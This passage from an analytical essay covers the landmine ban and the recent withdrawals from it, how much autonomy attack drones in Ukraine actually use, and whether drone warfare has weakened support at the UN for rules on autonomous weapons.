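The ban had large effects among its members. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. By 2025 only 12 remained on the campaign's list of producers, and only four of those appeared to be actively making or developing them. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. Legal trade in these mines had almost stopped by the mid-1990s, after the United States suspended exports in 1992 and other exporters followed, so the treaty mostly confirmed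 a change that had already happened.

Recorded casualties from mines and unexploded shells fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 3,500 in 2013. The treaty contributed to this fall, as did clearance and the end of several wars. The figures include people hurt by homemade mines, which armed groups lay without regard to any treaty.

The fall has since partly reversed. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 casualties for 2025, the most since 2020. About half were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has ever joined the treaty. But 39 of the 54 countries and areas with casualties were members, often because old mines or armed groups remained there.

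The treaty had some influence beyond its members, though hardly any on Russia. Without joining, Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States stopped making anti-personnel mines. In 2024, 173 states voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, and only Russia voted against it. American forces hardly used these mines for three decades after the Gulf War of 1991. But US policy has changed with almost every president. In late 2024 the Biden administration sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, despite its own 2022 policy against exporting them, and in 2025 the Trump administration dropped earlier limits.

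The treaty on cluster munitions, also negotiated outside the CCW, came into force in 2010 and bans their use, production, storage and transfer. It did not stop the United States, a non-member, from supplying cluster munitions to Ukraine from July 2023.

### The countries that left

No state withdrew from the landmine treaty for more than 25 years. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving it, saying that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced on 1 April that his country would prepare to leave too. He said Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted to be able to prepare for a changing situation.

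Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. It gave notice in September 2024, saying it needed the weapons for deterrence and defence.

The table lists the withdrawal dates. The campaign's 2025 report, Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* and the Polish defence site Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób* describe the plans.

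| Country | Treaty | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect | Plans reported since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 | To acquire the weapons for defence |
| Estonia | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | To acquire new stocks |
| Latvia | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | To buy mines, possibly with EU money |
| Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Talks with Poland and Ukraine on production |
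| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | One million mines, with production from 2028 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Almost 15 million mines, with production possibly from the end of 2026 |

The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* called this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

Unlike five countries at peace, Ukraine could not leave the landmine treaty. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but if the country is at war at that point, it has to wait until the war ends. On 18 July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty for as long as its war with Russia lasts.

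Supporters of Ukraine's suspension of the treaty argued that it had joined when it could rely on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. They said Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances. The campaign replied that governments wrote the treaty for wartime, allowed no exceptions and expressly ruled out leaving during a war. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) notes that several states lodged objections with the UN. The objectors have the better legal argument, since a ban on a weapon of war means little if a war suspends it, but the treaty gives them few means to act on their objections. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, a French report on the latest findings, says Ukraine has since used newly made anti-personnel mines,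 including 3D-printed ones that drones drop.

In late 2026 the treaty had 162 members. The Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined in 2025, and Lebanon in 2026. Members were due to begin their annual conference in Geneva on 30 November. The campaign's list of countries that make anti-personnel mines, or keep the option to do so, had grown from 12 to 15 and now included Poland.

### Did the mines become more useful?

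Only part of the evidence supports the claim that the war in Ukraine proved the value of anti-personnel mines and so destroyed the ban on them. In the summer of 2023, dense Russian minefields slowed Ukraine's counteroffensive in the south. These fields relied heavily on anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, but anti-personnel mines made them much more dangerous to clear on foot.

The armed forces of the countries that left the treaty rated the mines less highly. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that more effective modern weapons were available and that guarding minefields around the clock would take too many people. In December 2024, three months before the joint recommendation, Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that the country did not need to leave the treaty to defend itself. Finland's defence forces had written in 2022 that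 they did not consider the mines a critical capability. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International said that during Poland's withdrawal nobody presented data to show that the mines had stopped Russian forces. He was campaigning against the decision, but the military officials had no such motive.

These governments left the treaty mainly because they had become more afraid of Russia, much less because anyone had measured what the mines could do. Norway also borders Russia and stayed in. A weapon's usefulness in war is partly a judgement that governments make under pressure, and it can change within months. In 2021 Project Ploughshares could describe landmines and cluster bombs as weapons that armies once thought indispensable and most states now rejected.

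The lack of exceptions in the landmine treaty may have added to the pressure on members to leave. Reservations to the gas protocol let a country answer gas with gas and remain a party, while a member of the landmine treaty that faces an enemy with mines has to do without them or leave. A similar exception for mines might not have helped much, though. The threat of retaliation deterred gas attacks because both sides feared them, but Russia has little reason to fear mines that its neighbours lay on their own soil.

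### The wider record

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth studied many past attempts at arms control in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (CNAS, 2022). They argue that success depends on how much governments want a limit and how workable it is. Governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. A limit works better if it is clear, states can comply and see that others do, and only a few states have to agree. They also stress that arms control rarely succeeds completely, and that an agreement can still be worthwhile despite some violations.

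Their scheme fits all these cases. Gas seemed horrible and was only moderately useful, and the few powers that could use it on a large scale could draw a clear line against it. The submarine rules restricted a very useful weapon and depended on what captains did far out at sea. The landmine treaty worked without the great powers because most of its benefits, such as cleared land and destroyed stocks, did not require their agreement. It could do much less for a member with Russia on its border.

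The scheme explains past outcomes better than it would have predicted them. After a limit fails, one can always say that governments valued the weapon highly, and the Estonian and Latvian cases show how quickly that value can change. Even so, the scheme weakens the strong claim. Under it, mass use may raise a weapon's perceived value or make the line harder to draw, but it can also make the harm obvious, as it did with mines.

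The submarine rules are probably the most worrying precedent for autonomous weapons. When an enemy is jamming the radio link, a rule that a person must approve every target removes the main advantage of a drone that can carry on alone, much as the duty to surface removed the advantage of a submarine. Armies would give up less under a narrower ban, for instance on weapons that target people. Whether such a ban would work depends on how much autonomy soldiers already use and what they gain from it.

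## Drones in Ukraine: how much autonomy is in use

It is hard to find out which decisions drone software makes in Ukraine, because neither army publishes such details, manufacturers have reasons to exaggerate, and people use the word "autonomous" loosely. In April 2024 Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What's Next?* quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought it "pretty well accepted" that Ukraine had already moved to fully autonomous weapons. A year later, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who works at the center, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers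 for it.

Part of the disagreement is over what "autonomous" means. Ukraine had no legal definition of autonomy, and Bondar found that Ukrainians often used "autonomous" to mean "unmanned". In December 2024, for example, Ukrainian forces carried out their first fully unmanned assault, using dozens of ground robots and drones to attack Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, but people steered the machines by remote control.

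By April 2026 Bondar had changed part of her assessment, concluding in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone.

### From launch to impact

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter with explosives whose pilot sees through its camera. Some carry a terminal guidance module, usually smaller than a bar of soap, which consists of a chip with software and sometimes a camera. Manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 was one of the most widely used systems of this kind. An attack with the VGI-9 has six steps.

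1. The pilot enters a PIN that unlocks the targeting function, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use it.
2. The pilot flies the drone towards the front and watches the video and the strength of the signal. If jamming disrupts the link, the pilot switches on a cruise control, which holds height, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed area.
3. The pilot searches for a target, with an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen.
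4. The pilot decides what the object on the screen is.
5. The pilot locks the drone onto it.
6. Software flies the final approach and can follow a vehicle moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. While the link lasts, the pilot can still nudge the drone, for instance towards thinner armour.

A person therefore makes the choice that matters most for the definition of an autonomous weapon, and the software only carries it out. The same is true of a module costing about $50 to $100 from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law. The pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the truck on the screen, and one algorithm tracks the truck while another flies the drone.

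Long-range drones can cross a thousand kilometres of enemy territory with little human help. Ukraine's Lyutyi, which reportedly carried out up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, can fly parts of its route alone. Such drones may follow more than 1,000 waypoints, and some compare camera images with stored satellite images. But analysts choose the refinery beforehand and write a 15-to-20-page plan, and an operator told CSIS that the final approach was mainly manual.

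Software is also beginning to take over target recognition from pilots. ZIR, another Ukrainian module, detects infantry, cars, minivans, trucks and tanks, and can lock on from a kilometre away. A pilot who approves an object that software has already found and outlined decides less than one who found it alone, even if both press the same button. ZIR's makers want to let a drone find and attack targets within a set zone. The Fourth Law also hopes pilots will eventually only launch the drone and mark a point on a map.

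Even with a VGI-9, human control is incomplete, because a pilot who loses the link after lock-on can no longer stop the attack. Soldiers cannot call back an artillery shell either, but a shell does not follow a moving vehicle. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes about 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre, enough time for a crew to surrender or a civilian car to pull alongside.

### Why jamming led to terminal guidance

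Jammers disrupt the radio links that carry a drone's video and the pilot's commands by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. According to CSIS, Russian units surround valuable equipment with portable jammers that have a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones to cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones. Hills and buildings can block the signal when a drone flies low. The video may also reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which makes a fast vehicle very hard to hit.

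Most of these problems are worst near the target. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away is still outside a 300-metre jamming bubble, and no longer needs the link by the time it enters. Early target-recognition software worked from about 300 metres, which was barely enough, but by early 2025 the average lock-on range in combat was about a kilometre. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, software flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres.

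Soldiers and companies that CSIS interviewed estimated that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that one or two drones achieve what otherwise takes eight or nine. These estimates don't come from a controlled trial, and some of the people interviewed sell the modules. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30–50% of the time, so the software helps beginners most. Training on the automatic functions takes half an hour to a day, which matters to an army short of soldiers.

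Optical fibre is another way round jamming. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable that carries commands and video, so there is no radio signal to jam. The pilot can see the target and change course until impact. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, credits Russia with being the first to deploy these drones at scale. The cable's weight reduces the explosives a drone can carry and shortens its flight, and Bondar thinks these drawbacks explain the appeal of AI guidance on cheap Russian drones. Russia has also built mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay the signal to one another.

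Jamming therefore pushed both armies towards software, but it didn't force them to give up human control, because a drone flown over fibre-optic cable keeps a person in charge throughout, though with less range and payload. Terminal guidance already defeats much of the jamming while leaving the choice of target to a person, so a ban on full autonomy would take away less than it would if drones had no guidance at all. Full autonomy would help most when jamming or distance cuts the link before the pilot has found a target, or when one soldier wants to launch many drones at once.

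### How many drones, and who counted them

Most of the totals come from officials on both sides, who have reasons to overstate them. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament who sits on its defence committee, told the New York Times in March 2025 that drones caused about 70% of casualties in both armies. President Volodymyr Zelensky later said that drones accounted for more than 80% of enemy targets destroyed. Those targets included vehicles or equipment, so the two figures do not show a rise in the drones' share.

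Figures for AI guidance are much scarcer. CSIS reported that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of that year's production. The share has clearly grown since, but it is unclear by how much. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, reports that large-scale use of AI guidance began in 2025 on Ukraine's short-range drones and in 2026 on its fixed-wing drones for medium-range strikes. For longer-range attacks, *Potrjeno* (2026), an article on the Slovenian news site Siol.net, gives the Ukrainian defence ministry's estimate of its monthly capacity.

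| Figure | Period | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine made about 2 million drones, including more than 1.5 million FPV drones | 2024 | Ukraine's defence minister at the time, Rustem Umerov |
| Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones | 2025 | Ukraine's defence ministry |
| Ukraine can make more than 5,000 drone strikes a month beyond 20 kilometres | 2026 | Ukraine's defence ministry |
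| Russia made more than 1.5 million drones | 2024 | President Vladimir Putin |
| Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 and 400 Lancet drones | September 2025 | A Russian news site that Bondar cites |
| Drones caused about 70% of casualties in both armies | Early 2025 | Roman Kostenko |
| Drones destroyed more than 80% of the enemy targets that Ukraine destroyed | 2025 | President Zelensky |

Remotely piloted drones are certainly fielded. So is terminal guidance, on Russia's side as well as Ukraine's.

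### Russia's cheap drones and the V2U

Volunteers built the first Molniya drones in garages from foam, plywood and ordinary electronics. The Russian government then paid for mass production. The drone initially cost around $300, against about $50,000 for the Lancet, an older Russian attack drone with a similar role. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version now comes with basic AI guidance. The operator locks onto a target, and if the signal fails, the drone continues on its own.

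The Molniya's software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, which takes little computing power, but it does not recognise tanks or trucks. If the target disappears behind a tree and something else comes out, a system like this has no obvious way to detect the difference. This seriously weakens the argument that the pilot's original choice of target proves human control.

Claims about more advanced Russian weapons are often inflated. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, published video of one striking a Ukrainian sea drone, apparently under AI control. Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path looked as if a person was steering. Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, has promoted swarms of cooperating drones since 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that anyone has used its swarms in combat.

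The V2U is a more convincing example of autonomy. It is a small winged drone that carries up to three kilograms of explosives 40 to 60 kilometres. The drones Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile network modems, so an operator could have communicated with them, but those it intercepted in October and November had no modem or other link to an operator. They carried an Nvidia computer able to run image recognition, which reportedly uses contrast, shape and motion to look for vehicles, infrastructure and people. Ukrainian observers describe the drones choosing targets and flying in groups of six or seven. Bondar suggests that markings on the wings let them recognise each other, though she calls this an inference.

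The strongest evidence that the V2U is an autonomous weapon is that these later drones had no modem, so nobody could have steered or stopped them. It is less certain how well the V2U chooses targets. Much of the evidence comes from Ukrainian intelligence and specialists, who have an interest in showing Russian weapons as reckless, although Bondar also links the drone to civilian casualties. It is also uncertain how many Russia has launched. Bondar describes the V2U as fielded, but a series of wrecks is not enough evidence that ordinary units use it regularly.

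The V2U also matters for enforcing a ban. Zachary Kallenborn, a security analyst, told Scientific American in 2024 that an army could hide forbidden code from inspectors, and suggested examining weapons captured in battle instead. Ukrainian specialists did this with the V2U and learned a good deal from its lack of a modem. The method would work less well on a drone that has a radio link and a hidden setting that makes the drone ignore it.

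The table compares who decides at each step on three kinds of drone.

| Step | FPV drone without guidance | FPV drone with terminal guidance | Late-2025 V2U, as Bondar describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Pilot | Pilot, with cruise control through jamming | Software |
| Search | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Recognition | Pilot | Pilot, increasingly helped by software | Software |
| Choice of target | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
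| Final approach | Pilot | Software | Software |

### The "Terminator mode" test

*Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026), published in New Scientist on 10 June 2026, describes a Ukrainian test from about two years earlier. The source was Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center and spoke at a press conference at Ukraine's embassy in London. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to the front in about ten minutes, then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked whatever it found. Tyson quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video.

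A military unit ran the test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, according to *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* in the Greek edition of HuffPost. Kokhanovskyy did not oversee it. HuffPost reports that he supplied the technology, while *Potrjeno* reports that he insists the drones were not his company's, and both may be true. Afterwards the unit sent piloted drones to look at the area, and Kokhanovskyy said they found a couple of soldiers and one truck. He said that Ukraine had never used the system more widely.

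The evidence that autonomous drones killed the soldiers is thin. Nobody recorded the strikes. According to *Potrjeno*, the Ukrainians attributed the deaths to autonomous drones partly because the bodies looked like those of soldiers killed by ordinary drones. But ordinary drones were also hunting soldiers on that part of the front and would have left the same traces.

Headlines went further than the evidence. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) carried New Scientist's claim under a title that presents it as fact. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) is more careful, and notes that Ukraine has not confirmed the test and probably will not. The claim that these were the first such deaths is also doubtful, because there were earlier rumours that autonomous weapons had killed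 fighters in Libya in 2020. The 2023 reports of autonomous attacks in Ukraine concerned vehicles, with no known deaths.

The test is informative even if it killed nobody. Kokhanovskyy had little to gain from making up a weapon that his own government says it forbids, although publicity helps a company that sells drones. If his account is roughly right, Ukraine had a working drone that chose its own targets in 2024 and left it unused for two years despite a wartime shortage of soldiers. That would be evidence against the idea that armies adopt any weapon as soon as they can build it. But the drones may instead have worked badly, and nobody has published enough about them to rule that out.

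### What Ukraine forbids

At the same press conference, representatives of Ukraine's arms industry and its defence ministry said that Ukraine forbids using AI in the last stage of an attack because a human operator reduces the danger of killing Ukrainian troops or civilians. Kokhanovskyy added that the government was talking to manufacturers about whether to relax the rule.

The ban on AI in "the last stage" makes sense only if that stage is the decision to attack. *Potrjeno* describes it this way, as the moment of pulling the trigger. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on AI "during the final stage of target interception", which, taken literally, would outlaw the terminal guidance that Ukrainian drones use every day. CSIS found in 2025 that, in practice, operators could override the software and a person still made the decision to engage. But the army's long-term aim was to automate everything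 up to that decision.

The rule is therefore narrower than it sounds, and it is a national policy that Ukraine can change on its own. Both of the reasons officials gave for it would disappear if software could recognize Ukrainian soldiers and civilians more reliably than a tired pilot. Better software would not weaken an objection in principle to machines choosing whom to kill, but the officials did not offer one. But Ukraine also supports international rules on human control, which makes it awkward for the government to drop the rule altogether.

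In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an AI programmer in Ukraine's National Guard identified as "Jack" described the result as "task-level autonomy". He listed automatic tracking, assisted navigation, terminal guidance and locking onto a target by camera, all of which are compatible with the rule.

### Bode on air defence and the standard set by practice

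Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that armed forces lowered the accepted standard of human control decades before these drones existed. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), she and Tom Watts studied air-defence systems such as the American Patriot, which armed forces have automated step by step since the Cold War. They argue that operators control such a system only if they understand how it picks targets and where it goes wrong, know enough about the situation, and have a real chance to question what it proposes. Crews have often not met these conditions.

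During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later found that the batteries had worked largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software. The crews were formally in control, but they had a few seconds to overrule the computer and could not see how it had reached its decisions.

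Bode argues more broadly that states set rules through practice. When a defence ministry buys such a system, trains crews to supervise it and keeps it in service after an accident, it treats that amount of human control as good enough. Over decades, these decisions in many countries have set a standard that nobody debated in public. Diplomats may then agree that humans must keep control over weapons while meaning very different things, because some of them count a person at a console with a few seconds to press a button as control. On this account, the chance to adopt a strict rule had begun to shrink long before 2022.

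One objection is that air defences mostly fire at missiles and aircraft. Lucy Suchman, a sociologist at Lancaster University, told Scientific American that ethicists are more comfortable with automatic weapons on ships because they target ordnance and are unlikely to mistake something else for it. A government could accept weak control over systems that shoot at missiles and demand much stronger control over those that hunt soldiers, a distinction many supporters of a ban want. But the Patriot killed airmen because it mistook their aircraft for missiles, so a rule about targets does not solve every problem.

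The evidence from Ukraine partly contradicts Bode and partly supports her. Ukraine's rule on the final decision is still stricter than the standard in air defence, despite years of heavy pressure to loosen it. But daily use is settling what the rule means. Without any decision by a treaty conference, it has become normal to count a strike as human-controlled when the pilot chose the target and then lost all contact with the drone.

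In July 2026 the Ukrainian company SkyFall demonstrated an interceptor drone with an AI module that detects, tracks and pursues enemy drones by itself, according to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*. Few people will object to a machine chasing an uncrewed drone, but the same soldiers may use similar modules on drones that attack people, and habits from one job could easily carry over to the other. This worry is reasonable, but no one has yet shown that it happens.

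Bode's argument shows that use without public debate can weaken a standard, which supports the claim that mass use makes a ban harder. It doesn't show that states can't raise the standard later, as many did with landmines.

### Sudan and the Middle East

Drones have spread to other wars faster than autonomy has. In November 2026 Mother Jones cited a UN report that counted 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first six months of the year. Drone strikes caused more than 80% of them, and some of the drones were semi-autonomous. Israel's armed forces used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, and the United States has used AI-powered weapons and tools against Iran. Software that suggests targets does not make a weapon autonomous, because people can still decide whether to attack, though they may do so quickly and with little checking. If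 people chose most of the targets in Sudan, human control was not enough to protect civilians there, and a ban on autonomous weapons would have saved few of the victims.

### Which level of control is in mass use

As far as outsiders can tell, a person still chooses the target for the great majority of attack drones in Ukraine. Since 2025, software that guides drones on their final approach has come into wide use, and it often leaves the operator unable to stop the attack after choosing the target. A ban limited to weapons that select their own targets would therefore not cover most of the drones now in use.

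Weapons that act by themselves under human supervision have been common in air defence for decades, and interceptor drones may soon spread them further. Supervision is less useful for attack drones at the front, because it requires a radio link. Armies add autonomy software to these drones to cope with jamming, which can cut that link. An army that wants to go beyond terminal guidance is likely to skip supervised autonomy and use drones that have no operator after launch.

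Drones that find and attack soldiers and vehicles on their own are still rare. The V2U is the best-documented case, and the evidence for "Terminator mode" is one manufacturer's account. Armies have used loitering munitions that home in on radars for much longer, but radar signals are far easier to distinguish from civilian activity than shapes in a camera image are.

A ban on drones that choose human targets could therefore still come before they are widely used. It would be much harder to keep than the ban on blinding lasers, because Ukrainian and Russian units already have the airframes, cameras and guidance software, and their suppliers are working on the rest of the technology. Russia's V2U drone apparently already has no human operator, because its engineers left out a modem.

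## The UN talks on autonomous weapons: whether drone use reduced support for a ban

Most of the diplomatic record since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 doesn't suggest that the spread of drones reduced support for a ban. Campaigners did narrow their demand, but before the invasion. Government support for a treaty has held up or grown since then, and in the Geneva talks the CCW's members agreed in November 2026 to slightly more than they had in 2021. The main exception is the United States, which voted for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 and has voted against them since.

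### From a full ban to a mixture of bans and rules

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic called for a treaty banning states from developing, making or using fully autonomous weapons. Their report took the growing use of piloted drones as a sign of the weapons to come, according to *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025). In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked governments for national moratoriums while experts worked out a framework. Blanchard and Goussac suggest that governments felt little urgency because the autonomous weapons that existed then had caused no public outrage.

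Campaigners stopped seeking a complete ban between 2019 and 2021. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition formed in 2013 to seek the ban, published the elements of the treaty it wanted in late 2019. States would have a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. They would ban weapons that raise fundamental moral or legal problems, and regulate other systems that select and attack targets. On 12 May 2021, nine months before Russia invaded Ukraine, the ICRC adopted the position it still holds, which is to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

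The use of older weapons may still explain part of this change. Under the definition that diplomats came to discuss, a complete ban would arguably have covered many air defences already in service, and hardly any government would have given those up. That fits Bode's view that air defence lowered the standard of human control long before the war in Ukraine. The campaign also had other reasons to want a more precise demand. For example, Rosert and Sauer describe how hard it was to say which machines a ban on "killer robots" would cover.

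Stop Killer Robots kept its slogan after the demand for a ban had been dropped. Its page announcing the latest UN vote, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, still invited readers to sign a call for "a treaty banning killer robots". Anyone who compares the slogan with the proposals of 2026 could easily blame the war for a retreat that happened earlier.

The scope of governments' discussions in Geneva narrowed during the war. *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), by Alexander Kmentt, who runs disarmament policy at the Austrian foreign ministry and has been one of the main advocates of a treaty, describes the "two-tier approach" that many governments favour. States would ban autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully and regulate the others, for instance by limiting the area and time in which a weapon may operate. Kmentt thought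 the draft of November 2024 showed many states close to agreement on the rules needed to preserve human control, but he found it weak on weapons that target people.

The text the expert group finished on 5 September 2026 was weaker still. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) presented it as a first step towards treaty talks, because nearly 130 countries had agreed on a definition. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down". According to the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine, the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours on amendments and removed a requirement that a person check targets picked by AI before a strike.

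The removal of this rule fits the claim that use reduces support for a ban better than any other event in the talks after 2022. Software that suggests targets had become a normal part of war by 2026, so a rule on checking its suggestions would have constrained armies immediately. But the two governments that removed the rule had resisted binding limits for years.

### Four votes in the General Assembly

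The UN General Assembly, unlike the CCW, decides by majority, so its votes show how many governments will publicly support a resolution. Austria introduced the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. The table gives the votes in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and has the same members as the full Assembly.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against | Main request |
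|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | A report by the secretary-general |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Informal talks in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Completion of the Geneva draft with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Negotiation of rules |

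The number in favour was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023, although the request had become more demanding. Small differences between years mean little, because delegations miss votes. In 2023 the count dropped from 164 in the committee to 152 in the full Assembly in December. In 2024 it rose from 161 to 166, the figure Kmentt gives.

These votes are an imperfect test. The first took place 20 months after the invasion, so there is no prewar vote for comparison, though the four do cover the years in which AI guidance spread at the front. Voting yes also carries little risk, because the resolutions are not binding and a government can vote for negotiations that it expects Russia to block.

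A few governments changed their votes. India voted against in 2023 but has not done so since. Israel abstained in 2023 and 2024 and then voted against. China has abstained throughout. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* quotes Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, who thinks China is being deliberately ambiguous, since it says it favours a binding instrument "when the conditions have matured". Iran and Saudi Arabia also abstained in 2026.

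### How many governments want a treaty

Counts of the states that want a binding treaty are less exact than votes, and they vary with the question asked. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the campaign's research arm, Automated Decision Research, tracks support for one position over time. In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement in which 42 countries said the Geneva draft was good enough to start negotiations on. A year later, more than 70 countries agreed.

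| When | Number of states | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30 | A ban on fully autonomous weapons, by Human Rights Watch's count |
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiations on the basis of the Geneva draft |
| September 2026 | More than 70 | Negotiations on the basis of the Geneva draft |
| November 2026 | About 100 | New binding rules, by press counts at the conference |

Much of the rise in support since 2020 probably reflects an easier question, because a government that would never sign a complete ban may accept a mixture of bans and rules. The numbers therefore don't show that governments have turned against the weapons, but they are evidence against the idea that the drone war has made governments less willing to support a treaty. The increase from 42 to more than 70 is the strongest evidence, since the question stayed roughly the same while AI guidance was spreading in Ukraine.

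Journalists disagree about whether France and Germany belong to the hundred. WGCU listed both among at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian article that retells the Guardian's report, lists both with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as opposing a binding law and preferring a voluntary agreement. The two accounts may describe the same policy. According to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, France was seeking support for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, which a reporter could describe as either position. If so, some of the apparent majority for a treaty supports something weaker.

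### The American reversal

The United States never wanted a binding treaty. Politico's *US, Russia block formal talks on whether to ban "killer robots"* (2018) reported that the two countries had stopped the CCW from opening formal negotiations in September 2018. Frank Sauer, a German expert on autonomous weapons, said that week's talks showed a growing rift between the camps. Amnesty International UK said the Sixth Review Conference failed in December 2021 "notably after opposition from Russia and the USA".

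The Biden administration therefore gave up nothing by voting for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, which called for reports and discussions. In 2025, with Donald Trump as president, the United States voted no. Since then it has become more openly hostile to limits. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy promised American dominance in autonomous weapons. In early October 2026 Washington proposed five years of work on a non-binding text.

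The timing suggests that the election explains the change in the US vote better than drone use does. The United States voted yes in the second and third years of the war, when Ukraine was already producing drones by the million. WGCU also describes a general distrust of international law under Trump, including sanctions on the International Criminal Court, and neither is related to drones.

The war did influence American arms policy. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to buy cheap drones much faster, and his memorandum cited the share of casualties they caused in Ukraine. A government that thinks it is behind in drones has a new reason to vote against limits on them. A different president might also have sped up drone purchases and still voted for more talks, so the war probably strengthened American opposition without causing it.

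### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's members review the treaty every five years, and their Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that states negotiate a binding treaty within one year. Human Rights Watch and its allies had asked for the same timetable. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules.

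IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, speak only at the end. No other state backed the demand. Before the conference, Excélsior had reported that Russia wanted to stop the EU from denouncing the invasion of Ukraine there. For much of the week delegates had to meet informally behind closed doors, and the chair cancelled several formal sessions.

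The war did obstruct the talks in this way, but because of the quarrel between Russia and Europe. Russia could have used the same tactic in talks on an unrelated subject.

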